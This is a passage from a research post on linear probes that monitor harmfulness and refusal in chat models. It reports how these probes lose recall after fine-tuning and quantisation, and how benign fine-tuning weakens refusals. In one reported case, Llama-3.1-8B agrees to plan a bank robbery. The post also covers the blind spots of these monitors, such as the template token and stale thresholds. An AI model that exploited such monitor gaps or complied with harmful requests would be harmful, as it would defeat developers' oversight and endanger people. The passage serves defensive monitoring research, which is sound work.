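Across all the updates, harmfulness probes had a large drop in 36% of cases. Their median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but their median recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points, so a developer who checked only AUROC could miss the decline. The probes that Duan calls "refusal-compliance" monitors had large drops least often, in 8% of cases. However, their labels come from XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts, so this result provides little evidence about probes that detect the model's own refusals.

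Duan could repair the damage without new labels by realigning the updated model's activations with the old ones. This restored the probe's accuracy in all 111 cases that needed repair, but it doesn't show whether the model still uses the signal.

That distinction matters because fine-tuning can weaken refusals while leaving the harm reading almost unchanged. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on eight chat models and applied them unchanged to 138 versions fine-tuned on harmless data, such as everyday instructions and maths problems. Compliance with harmful requests still rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of those versions. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, began complying with a request to plan a bank robbery after training on 1,600 ordinary instructions.

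The table shows how well the old probes still separated harmful from harmless requests, where 1 means as well as before the fine-tuning.

| | Instruction token | Template token |
|---|---|---|
| Separation kept, versions that still refused | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| Separation kept, versions with weaker refusals | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Harmful requests missed at the old threshold, versions with weaker refusals | at most 3% | 39% (median) |

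At the instruction token, the probe worked even in a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 92% of the harmful requests. At the template token, harmful requests shifted towards the harmless side, and those that a model answered shifted furthest. The probe still ranked requests well there, with AUROCs of at least 0.981, so resetting the threshold would recover most of the harmful requests it missed.

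These results look more reassuring than Duan's, perhaps because Cao and colleagues mostly compared openly harmful requests with everyday instructions, which differ in many ways besides harm. Duan's harmfulness prompts were harder to separate from the start. Duan also read the last token of the formatted prompt, where Cao and colleagues found the larger change.

The stable reading at the instruction token could mislead a developer who chose a target by causal tests. In the aligned model, a refusal usually followed a high reading there, but many fine-tuned versions answered despite an equally high reading. The signal has probably lost some of its influence on refusal, though Cao and colleagues did not test this by steering or removing it. A probe's AUROC at that token would not show this loss of influence.

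*A necessity check for linear safety probes* quotes a remark from the Claude Mythos Preview system card that features' effects on behaviour often shifted during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. These shifts made it hard for Anthropic to explain changes in behaviour by features becoming more or less active. The post's results for Mistral-7B fit the remark, since they also differed between training checkpoints.

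After quantisation, rechecking the threshold on recent traffic, including refusals, may be enough. After fine-tuning, the developer should also collect new replies from the updated model before measuring recall, because it will answer a different set of requests. The steering and ablation results apply only to the tested version, so the developer should also repeat those experiments if the choice of target depended on them.
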